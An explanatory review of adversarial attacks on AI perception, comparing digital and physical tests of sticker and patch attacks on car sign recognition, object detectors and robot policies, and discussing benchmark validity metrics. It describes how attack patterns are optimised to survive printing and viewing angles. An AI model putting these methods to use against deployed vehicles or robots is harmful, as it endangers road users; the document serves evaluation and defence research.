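# What the gap between digital and physical attack tests teaches about testing the robustness of deployed AI

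## Adversarial attacks, robustness scores and the machines they concern

An adversarial attack on machine perception is a deliberate change to what a machine sees, made so that its recognition software gives a wrong answer. The change may be a faint alteration to an image file or a sticker on a road sign. Researchers have studied such attacks on neural networks since 2013, mostly on image files, and their figures carry over badly to the machines people use. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks, which use stickers to hide a sign from a car, on four recent car models that read road signs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against recognition models the attacks were not designed on. On the cars, 2 of 30 test combinations worked, or 6.67%. The attack with the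 highest published rate, 89.8%, did not hide a sign from any car, but the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes, keeping the stop sign off one car's display in all three runs.

Some of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% comes from differences in what was counted. Earlier papers generally counted single camera frames in which a recognition model erred, whereas the car test counted whole drives past a sign. Three runs per combination is also very few. But the difference in counting can't easily explain why the attack with the weakest published results did better in the car test than the one with the strongest.

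### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model makes an error. Take an image classifier, a network $f$ that maps an image $x$ to a label, and suppose that it gives $x$ the correct label $y$. In the original, digital form of the problem the attacker looks for a pattern of pixel changes $\delta$ such that

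$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| < \varepsilon.$$

The second condition limits the size of the change. In the main experiments of *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed no pixel by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. People see a change this small as slight noise, if they notice it at all. Random noise causes far fewer errors than a pattern computed to cause them, even when the noise is much stronger.

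Attackers compute the pattern with the same tools used to train a network. Training calculates a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, and uses the gradient of that loss (the direction in which it changes fastest) to adjust the network's internal weights until the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker minimizes a loss that falls as the network gets closer to that answer.

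To make an adversarial patch, the attacker picks one region of an image and changes only the pixels inside it, with no limit on the size of the change. If the patch is optimised over many different images, it can work in scenes the attacker has never seen. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, a patch by Brown and colleagues that makes a classifier report a toaster when the picture clearly shows something else, such as a cat.

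Attackers in the physical world favour patches because cameras lose faint noise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the physical version of an adversarial example as

$$x + R(M(\delta), c),$$

where $M$ stands for manufacturing the pattern, for instance on a printer, and $R$ for capturing it again through a sensor under conditions $c$, such as the light, the distance and the viewing angle. Both steps distort the pattern, so designers often optimise it over many simulated changes of viewpoint and lighting (expectation over transformation). A digital test applies the attack to image files and skips $M$ and $R$ altogether; a physical test puts a real object in front of a real camera.

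### What the attacker knows

Every attack result depends on a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a white-box attack as one whose attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute the gradient directly. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

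Carmakers don't publish their networks, though. An attacker who can't inspect the target can design the pattern on a substitute, usually a public model for the same task, and then try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and all 30 combinations in the car study were of this kind. According to several papers that Vassilev and colleagues review, transfer works partly because different models learn overlapping boundaries between labels. An attacker can also send the target many inputs and learn from its outputs. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is easy with an online service but hard with a car that has to be driven past a sign to produce an output.

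### Early history

Spam filters were an early target, in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found how to use gradients to build adversarial examples, one of them against the deep networks that classify images. These attacks were all digital until 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), judged that these printouts seemed to work only in limited settings, such as right in front of the camera with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which appeared at a major conference in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier gave the wrong label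 they had chosen in 100% of images from lab settings and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. By October 2017 other researchers had responded with a paper that argued what its title states, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A classifier labels an image already cropped to one object, while a detector must also find the object in the whole scene, which makes it harder to fool. The sticker method's designers extended it to detectors in 2018. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, but like the earlier results, this one concerned the networks of its time.

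### What the scores count

The attack success rate is the share of frames, trials or runs in which an attack has its intended effect. Wei, Tang and colleagues give a common formula:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of objects that the model recognises correctly when there is no attack, and $F_i$ is 1 if it still recognises object $i$ under attack and 0 if it doesn't. Objects that the model misses even without an attack don't count towards the attack success rate. If a detector finds 200 signs in clean images and only 80 of those once the stickers are on, the attack success rate is 60%.

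Robust accuracy, the defender's measure, is the share of all test inputs that a model still gets right under attack. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, on 102 randomly chosen images, the classifier got 85.3% of the clean files right and had a robust accuracy of 36.3%. A paper could report that the attack left 63.7% of images wrong. The formula above leaves out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which gives a success rate of about 57% (assuming that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one). Both figures are correct, so 64% in one paper and 57% in another may describe the same result.

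A score of either kind is a statement about one model, one attack and one set of conditions. Kurakin and colleagues' own results show how much hangs on the last two. The 36.3% came from a simple attack that changes the image in a single step. A more elaborate attack, which pushes the image bit by bit towards the label that the network considers least likely, left the same classifier with an accuracy of 1.0% on image files. Anybody with only those two numbers would call the second attack far stronger. Then the team printed and photographed the images, and the order reversed:

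| Attack (no pixel changed by more than 16) | Accuracy on attacked image files | Accuracy on photographs of attacked printouts |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Step by step towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Each row uses a separate random sample of at most 102 images, so small differences between rows could be due to chance, but these differences aren't small.

The choice of model matters just as much. The sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in 84.8% of frames against the classifier its designers targeted, but in only 18.9% in the car study, against models they had not designed it on. Wang, Xie and colleagues then found that it worked in all three runs on one car's stop-sign function and in none of three on another's. Even on the first car, it failed completely when they had designed the stickers on a different substitute model. A success rate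 for this method is therefore meaningful only when the target is specified.

Robust accuracy has another weakness: it depends on the strength of the tester's attack. A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that performed well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. A measured robust accuracy is therefore at best an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack, under the same limits on what the attacker may change, could fool the model on more inputs.

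### From the camera to the brakes

The tests described so far each target a single model. In a car or a robot, that model is one in a series of connected components. A self-driving car approaching a stop sign is an example.

Light from the scene passes through a lens and falls on a sensor, which records raw brightness values. An image processor turns those values into an ordinary colour picture. The perception model, usually an object detector, lists the objects in the picture, each with a position, a label and a degree of confidence. A tracker links these lists from frame to frame, so that the car doesn't lose track of a pedestrian whom the detector misses once. Such trackers typically keep a lost object for three seconds at most, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues. The planner chooses the car's response to the objects around it, such as stopping at the line, and the controller carries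 it out by braking and steering.

Attackers can interfere at several points in this chain. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025) classifies an attack as physical if it acts before or during image capture, and as digital if it acts on the pixels afterwards. Attackers can change the scene by putting stickers on the sign, and some have shone projectors or lasers at objects. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that instead puts a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera lens.

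A digital test starts with an image file, so it leaves out the scene, the lens, the sensor and usually the image processor. If the tester then scores the detector's output, the test also leaves out the tracker, the planner and the controller. This is a model-level measurement, and it covers only one component of the system. A system-level measurement records what the whole machine did, such as whether it drove past the stop line. A model-level score can overstate or understate an attack's effect on the machine. If the detector misses a sign in some frames, the tracker may retain the sign through those frames, and the attack fails. If the detector reports a sign that isn't there, the tracker may retain the false sign after the detector stops reporting it.

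Unlike a folder of images, a machine can also work in a closed loop, where each action changes what the system sees next. When the car brakes, the camera gets a different view than if the car had driven on. Recorded video can't reproduce this, since the next frame is the same whatever the model outputs for the current one. In a closed loop a mistake can shrink or grow. A robot arm that misjudges the position of a cup may get a better view as it moves closer and correct itself, or it may knock the cup over and face a scene unlike anything in its training.

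### Robots with one network in place of the chain

Many recent robots don't have most of this chain. A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and puts out robot movements. Developers build one by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The name came in with Google DeepMind's RT-2. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

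$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

The observation $o_t$ consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and readings $q_t$ from the robot's joints and grippers. The output $A_t$ is a chunk of the next $H$ actions. Chunks help because the robot needs commands tens of times a second, while these models are so large that they may run only a few times a second. Most of the recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

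In the simplest designs, such as RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA, one network handles every step from image to movement. Other designs split the work between a slow network that interprets the scene and a fast one that moves the robot, or have a high-level model pass on output that a person can read, such as the next subtask in words or a path drawn on the image.

In the single-network design, an attacker's patch goes into the same network that chooses the movements, with no separate planner to apply its own rules. Most VLA models also use observations only from the current moment, so they lack the tracker's memory of what was there a second ago. Each chunk commits the robot to several movements based on one observation, so a single bad image can steer the arm until the next chunk arrives.

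An attack on a single-network VLA model also has to be scored differently from one on a car's detector. The detector outputs labels that a tester can check against the street, but the VLA model need not output any list of objects, so there may be no missed stop signs to count. The tester can compare the robot's movements with those it would have made without the patch, but a different movement isn't necessarily a failure, since there are many ways to pick up a cup. To find out whether the attack mattered, the tester has to let the robot attempt the task, in simulation or on a real arm, and see whether it succeeds. Each attempt is called a rollout.

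## What it means for a test to predict behaviour in use

A robot that completes 160 of 200 rollouts in a simulator has an 80% success rate there. Whether it will also succeed 80% of the time in somebody's kitchen depends on the test as well as the robot. A test has predictive validity to the extent that its scores predict how systems later behave in use. The idea comes from psychology and education, where an entrance exam has predictive validity if the applicants who do well in it also do well in their courses. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies such ideas to AI agents, treats predictive validity as one kind of criterion validity, which is agreement between a score and an outside measure of what is being tested.

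Validity belongs to the conclusions drawn from a test score, and the same score can support one conclusion but not another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) works out which assumptions each conclusion needs. A test score can be used to estimate the expected score on more data from the same source if the test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled and plentiful. A conclusion about other data also needs evidence that scores hold up when the data change. A decision based on the score further assumes that the decision rule reflects the real benefits and drawbacks.

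Establishing a test's predictive validity requires comparing its scores with results from use. One source of those results is field-testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as evaluation in a real-world, operational environment. Such comparisons are uncommon. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which just under half came with no reported argument or evidence that they measure what they claim to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines how well 56 benchmarks agree with one another, which is informative, but two tests can agree and both fail to predict behaviour in use.

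Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) directly compared predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour in language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an older model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their predictions before looking at the rates in actual use. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, the 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even with a correlation this high, the forecast for a particular risk can be very bad. For one misbehaviour, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, the method was also no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay as it was with the previous model, although it was better for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours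 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Repeatability, distribution shift and overfitting

A repeatable test gives the same result when somebody runs it again. This is useful, but the result can be wrong every time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study of attack success rates for chatbots, distinguishes sampling variation from systematic mismeasurement. Running more trials reduces sampling variation but not systematic error. Kurakin and colleagues could have rerun their step-by-step attack on image files a thousand times without learning how much weaker it is on photographs of printouts.

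Attack tests aren't always repeatable either. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared different implementations of the same attacks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result from any attack tested. One well-known attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Two testers who think they are running the same attack could therefore get very different results for the same model.

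Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in the test and the inputs in use, as when a detector tested in California is used in snow. It often makes predictions fail, but a prediction can also hold despite it. In an example Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet in 2019, following the original procedure. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs long used as the standard test for image classifiers. Well-known classifiers did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same, so anyone who had used the old test to pick the best classifier would still have picked correctly. A prediction can also fail with no shift in the inputs, for instance if the tester counts missed frames and the user cares about missed stops.

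Overfitting to a benchmark happens when developers or the training process adapt a system to the peculiarities of a test, which raises its score without making it more useful. In the ImageNet case, Recht and colleagues instead attributed the drop in accuracy to small differences in how they had collected the new images. Overfitting was an obvious possible explanation, since researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the old images. But the drop was smaller for the newer, more accurate classifiers, and overfitting should not have made it shrink.

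Robot navigation offers a clearer case of overfitting. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room, copied it into a simulator and ran the same navigation programs in both. Some programs had learned in training to take shortcuts by sliding along walls in the simulator, but a real robot stops when it hits a wall. Making the simulated room look more real would not have fixed this mismatch. With the simulator's standard settings, success in simulation barely correlated with success on the robot (0.18).

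Attacks can overfit too, as the stop-sign stickers did to the classifier they were designed on.

### Exposure, error and consequence

To see what a laboratory figure leaves out, it helps to write down the quantity that people outside the laboratory care about. Let $c$ stand for the conditions of one encounter, such as one approach to a stop sign: the light, the distance, the weather, whatever is stuck to the sign. Divide all possible conditions into cases that don't overlap. Then

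$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_c P(c)\; P(\text{error} \mid c)\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{error}, c).$$

$P(c)$ is the exposure, meaning how often the condition occurs. The next factor is the model's error rate in that condition, and the last is the consequence, meaning the probability that an error there leads to harm. The formula covers only harm that follows from a model error, so it leaves out harm caused by a car's brakes failing.

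The numbers in this example are invented:

| Condition | Exposure | Error rate | Harm per error | Harms per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.950 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.5 |
| Low sun | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 19.6 |
| Stickers on the sign | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 8.0 |

The total is about 37 harms per million approaches. The stickers have by far the highest error rate, which would be a paper's headline result, but they contribute the least harm. Low sun contributes the most, with an error rate of only 2%.

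A laboratory result usually estimates only the error rate, in conditions the experimenter picked. Printing the attack and photographing it brings that estimate closer to the error rate in front of a real camera. Only a test of the whole vehicle can show the consequence of an error. None of these tests measures exposure.

Many published figures nevertheless contain an exposure term that nobody intended as one. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, printed patches designed to hide a green vase from an object detector and tried them in 20 conditions: five distances, two patch positions and two light bulbs, with 500 frames each. Their score for a patch $P$ subtracts detections with the patch from detections without it:

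$$S(P,E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{f_{\emptyset,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of conditions, $n$ is the number of frames per condition, and $f_{\emptyset,e}$ and $f_{P,e}$ are the detections in condition $e$ without and with the patch. Subtracting the baseline improves on counting misses, because the detector sometimes missed the vase even without a patch. (A plain white square of paper scored 0.241, which was higher than the score of one of the three computed patches.) But dividing by $|E|$ gives every condition the same weight, as if all twenty were equally common in the world.

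The best patch scored 0.536 and the runner-up 0.424. Recalculating the scores for each bulb from the published counts gives 0.71 for both patches under the halogen bulb, but 0.37 for the best patch and 0.14 for the runner-up under the LED. The best patch's whole lead therefore comes from the LED tests, and the two would be equally effective in a building with only halogen lamps. The conditions a system is exposed to can change which attack looks worse, as well as how bad it looks.

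### When somebody chooses the conditions

For low sun, $P(c)$ is a frequency. An engineer with enough recorded driving can estimate how often the sun stands low behind a stop sign. For stickers, it isn't a frequency in the same sense, because somebody decides to put them there. Stickers have an exposure of 0.001 in the table, but every car approaching a sign that an attacker has picked meets them. The expected harm at that sign is 8,000 per million approaches, more than 200 times the overall figure. The attacker can also raise the consequence by choosing a sign at a blind junction, where an error is more likely to end in a crash.

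This changes what a tester should calculate. Write $a$ for everything the attacker controls and $w$ for what they can't control, such as the speed of the car. The harm per encounter from the best available attack is

$$\max_{a \in A} \sum_w P(w \mid a)\; P(\text{error} \mid a,w)\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{error},a,w).$$

The threat model determines the set $A$. If the attacker has to leave the stickers up for a month, the weather is part of $w$ and the formula averages over it. If they can hold up a sign by hand when the light is right, the weather is part of $a$ and the formula takes the maximum over it. For the winning patch in the vase experiment, the average over the 20 conditions is 0.536. But an attacker who can arrange to have the patch in the centre, under the halogen bulb at 10 inches, has a success rate of 100%, because in those conditions the detector found the vase in all 500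 frames without the patch and in none with it.

The formula gives the harm if somebody attacks. No perception test measures how often people will attack, because that depends on their motives and opportunities. Past frequency is a weak guide because attackers respond to what they learn. A published method or a newly installed defence can change what they do next.

Chouldechova and colleagues similarly treat each attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that is defined only once the tester specifies a threat model, including a stipulated distribution over the attacker's goals. If testers in two papers stipulate different distributions, they are estimating different quantities, however many trials they run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that the rate also depends on the scoring rule and the sampling method.

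### Level, order and profile

A test may predict some aspects of behaviour in use but not others. It predicts the level of performance if a score of 80% means roughly 80% in use. It predicts the order of systems if the system with the better score also does better in use. It predicts the profile of one system if the changes that hurt it most in the test, such as poor light or an unfamiliar object, also hurt it most in use. Models ranked in the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet as on the original, but their scores were different.

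Robotics researchers who compare simulators with real trials have standard measures for this. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated success rate, and $N$ the number of policies. Pearson correlation measures how close the points $(S_i, R_i)$ lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

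Spearman correlation looks only at ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank in reality, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found both wanting. Pearson correlation penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly along a curve, and it can swing on tiny differences when all the policies are about equally good. Spearman correlation penalises a swap of two nearly equal policies as heavily as a swap of a good one and a bad one. They proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by the real gap between the two policies:

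$$V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big], \qquad \text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j V_{ij}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if two policies rank in a different order in simulation than in reality, and 0 otherwise. The score counts only each policy's worst violation, and a lower score is better.

Take four policies with these invented scores:

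| Policy | Real | Simulated | Simulated minus real | Real rank | Simulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |

The simulator swaps A and B. The squared rank differences add up to $1+1+0+0=2$, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The real scores of A and B differ by 0.10, which is the worst violation for each of them. C and D have no violations, so MMRV is $(0.10+0.10+0+0)/4 = 0.05$. If the simulator had swapped B and C instead, $\rho$ would still be 0.8, but MMRV would double to 0.10 because their real scores are further apart.

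The simulated scores are wrong by 0.23 on average. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on simulated tests of surgical robots, calls the average of $S_i - R_i$ the mean bias error and reports it beside the correlations. This is good practice because Pearson correlation can't detect this kind of error. Adding a constant to every simulated score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves $r$ unchanged. Here $r$ is about 0.96 despite the error. A simulator can therefore have a high $r$ and be badly calibrated, although *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes Pearson correlation as capturing "score-level calibration".

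Which of these errors matters depends on the decision. If a warehouse will accept only a policy that succeeds at least 80% of the time, it needs an accurate success rate. Using the simulator's results, it would approve A and B, neither of which qualifies. Claims that a machine fails less than once in a given number of hours likewise need an accurate failure rate. If the bias were known and steady, one could subtract it, but it takes real trials to establish that, and B's bias is 50% larger than that of the others.

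A developer choosing between the four policies needs to know only their order. Using the simulator, they would choose B, whose real success rate is 0.10 below that of the best policy, and would correctly reject C and D. Li and colleagues intended the simulator for this kind of use. They wanted a signal for improving policies and said they weren't trying to reproduce real behaviour one to one. A correct order can't justify a release, because even the best of the four policies may be unfit for use.

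Measures of order have limits too. When all the policies are within 0.02 of each other in reality, MMRV can't exceed 0.02, even for a simulator that ranks them at random. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, computes its correlations over 16 pairs of method and task. Pooling gives more data points, but some of the correlation may come from hard tasks being hard in both simulation and reality, which doesn't help in choosing a method. A test also has to separate systems before it can order them. Kaur points out that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike can't help tell them apart.

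When scores change under new conditions, rankings sometimes change too. Classifiers kept their order on the rebuilt ImageNet, but Kurakin and colleagues' two attacks swapped places once the images were printed and photographed. One plausible reason is that an attack computed on image files may depend on fine detail that printing destroys, so the attack that best exploits that detail would lose the most effectiveness.

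For the profile, *A Practical Recipe* uses a normalised perturbation sensitivity. For policy $m$ and perturbation $d$, with $S_{m,d}$ the success rate under that perturbation,

$$I_{m,d} = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{m,d'} - S_{m,d}}{\max_{d'} S_{m,d'} - \min_{d'} S_{m,d'}}.$$

The least damaging perturbation gets 0 and the most damaging gets 1. The tester calculates the same quantity from the real trials and compares the two. With invented numbers for one policy:

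| Perturbation | Real success | Real sensitivity | Simulated success | Simulated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different lighting | 0.70 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Reworded instruction | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Objects moved | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.30 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The profiles match perfectly. A developer could rely on this simulator to decide what to fix first, which conditions to check on the real robot, or which objects to keep out of its workspace, but not to estimate the size of the problem. Going from the mildest perturbation to the worst lowers the success rate by 0.20 in simulation and 0.40 in reality, and the normalisation removes that difference. The normalisation also inflates noise. If a policy's success rates all lie between 0.49 and 0.52, the lowest still becomes 0 and the highest 1, even though a handful of rollouts could produce that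 gap by chance.

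## From the image file to the printed object

A pattern that causes many errors in image files often causes fewer once printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured this difference on a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, using patches computed against two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence that the object was present was 0.97. It fell to 0.66 when the team pasted the patches into the images, but only to 0.90 when they printed the patches and stuck them on the objects. The printed patches caused less than a quarter of the drop that the digital ones did, even though the camera was only half a metre away and the printer was an industrial model costing about $35,000.

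A detector reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold, commonly 0.3, so a drop in confidence causes an error only if it crosses that threshold. At 0.3, the pasted patches would have hidden the object in 2 of the 10 pairings of object and detector, and the printed ones in none. The attack was therefore fairly weak even on image files. Results also varied a lot around the averages. The printed patch lowered YOLOv3's confidence in the cup from 0.97 to 0.58, but YOLOv3 was slightly more confident about the potted plant with the patch (0.87) than without it (0.81).

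### Colour and sensor noise

Printers can't reproduce every colour in an image file, and cameras alter the colours again. When Biton and colleagues compared pasted patches with photographs of the printed ones, 99.34% of the pixels differed. That figure exaggerates the difference, because a pixel that is only one shade darker counts as different. Even between photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78.26% of the pixels differed, mostly because of noise.

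The largest difference at any pixel is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 255, it averaged 221 between pasted and printed patches and 75 between successive photographs. Some of the 221 may come from imperfect alignment, since a slight shift in a sharp edge can turn a pixel next to it from black to white. Still, an attacker who optimises a pattern on a single image file has not prepared it for the changes that come with printing or for the variation between photographs.

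### The dispute of 2017

Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some printed attacks survive being photographed. But a car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and in July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles* that this protects the car. They tested altered stop signs from changing distances and angles, and the networks recognised the signs in most of the pictures. Their explanation was that an attack computed for one view works only over a narrow range of distances, so a car might misread the sign in a few frames and read it correctly in the rest. They left open whether anybody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

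Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues did so within the month, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their best-known object is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write the version for patches as

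$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\, y'\big)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ is an image drawn from a collection $X$, and $t$ is a transformation drawn from a set $T$, such as a rotation by 40 degrees combined with a reduction to half size. The image containing the transformed patch is $t(x,p)$. The network $f_\theta$ processes that image, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the attacker's chosen label $y'$. The attacker can't average over every image and transformation, so each step draws a few at random, computes the gradient and adjusts the patch. A detail that helps in only one view contributes little to the average, so the optimisation favours patterns that work across many views. These patterns tend to be more conspicuous to people.

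Lu and colleagues were right about the attacks that existed when they wrote. Braunegg and colleagues agree that attacks made without expectation over transformation typically fail in the real world. But the title of Lu's paper was in effect a prediction about attacks that nobody had built yet, and it was out of date within weeks. The reply was also limited, because the turtle fooled a classifier and cars use detectors. The October 2017 paper from Lu's group on stop signs and standard detectors made this point. In 2018 Chen and colleagues largely overcame this limitation by using expectation over transformation to make stop signs that the detector Faster R-CNN found but mislabelled.

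The method prepares a patch only for the transformations in $T$. If the attacker leaves out side views, or simulates distances only up to five metres when the car is thirty metres away, the patch may fail for the same reason as the ones Lu and colleagues tested.

### Size in the image

The patches in APRICOT, a public dataset of photographed attacks, were made with expectation over transformation, and they still lost most of their effect. Braunegg and colleagues computed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. For the digital test they pasted each patch into 15 photographs. For the physical test they printed the patches ten inches wide and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs of them in public places with their phones. The table gives the share of images in which the detector reported an object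 at the patch's position, when the detector was the one that the patch was designed on:

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| SSD | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| RetinaNet | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop a patch digitally and have some confidence that it will work in the real world. The digital and physical tests rank the three detectors in the same order for false reports of any object. For reports of the intended object, the patches did much better against RetinaNet than against SSD in the digital test, but slightly better against SSD when printed.

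Printing may have caused none of the fall from 0.50 to 0.17, because the pasted patches were also much larger than the printed ones. Pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, whereas printed ones generally filled about 2% of the photograph, less than the 5% minimum that Braunegg and colleagues had simulated when they optimised the patches. The results for patches that filled less than 10% of the image allow a fairer comparison. Against Faster R-CNN, pasted patches of this size produced the intended object in 7% of 100 images, and printed ones in 15% of 333 photographs. Printing and photography probably did reduce false reports of any object, which fell from 80% to 41% among these small patches.

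As a patch moves away from a camera, the camera records fewer pixels of it, and each pixel blends several neighbouring colours. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that this blurs fine detail and weakens the attack. They built patches from larger areas of uniform colour and tested them on life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at distances of two to nine metres. At most distances, the new patches lowered the detector's scores more than an older design did, although the results were erratic. The researchers showed the patches on a screen, so the experiment provides little evidence about printer colours.

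In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encountered a much more extreme change of size. They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had trained further on images taken from above. One of these three had an average precision of 0.71 on its test images (average precision summarises a detector's accuracy, and 1 is perfect). Pasting in a patch of random pixels left this unchanged, but an optimised patch lowered it to 0.14, and a larger one to 0.02. The team then fixed printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route through a desert property in California, and filmed it from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in which a printed patch worked.

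Close-up phone photographs of the same printouts did cause false detections, so printing alone hadn't ruined the patches. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the problem. In the satellite images they used for one patch, each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground. A patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres across, but the printed one was 1.2 metres. Even on image files, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect in the example they show.

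### Light

A pasted patch usually keeps its full brightness and contrast, even on a sign that stands in shade. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, built a benchmark that corrects for this. It contains 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign they estimated the camera's angle and the lighting, and they adjust any patch to match before adding it. The lighting adjustment is

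$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta,$$

where $P$ is the patch, $\alpha$ sets its contrast and $\beta$ its brightness. They estimate both numbers by comparing the photographed sign with a clean drawing of the same kind of sign. On a dull day $\alpha$ is small, so the patch's colours move closer together.

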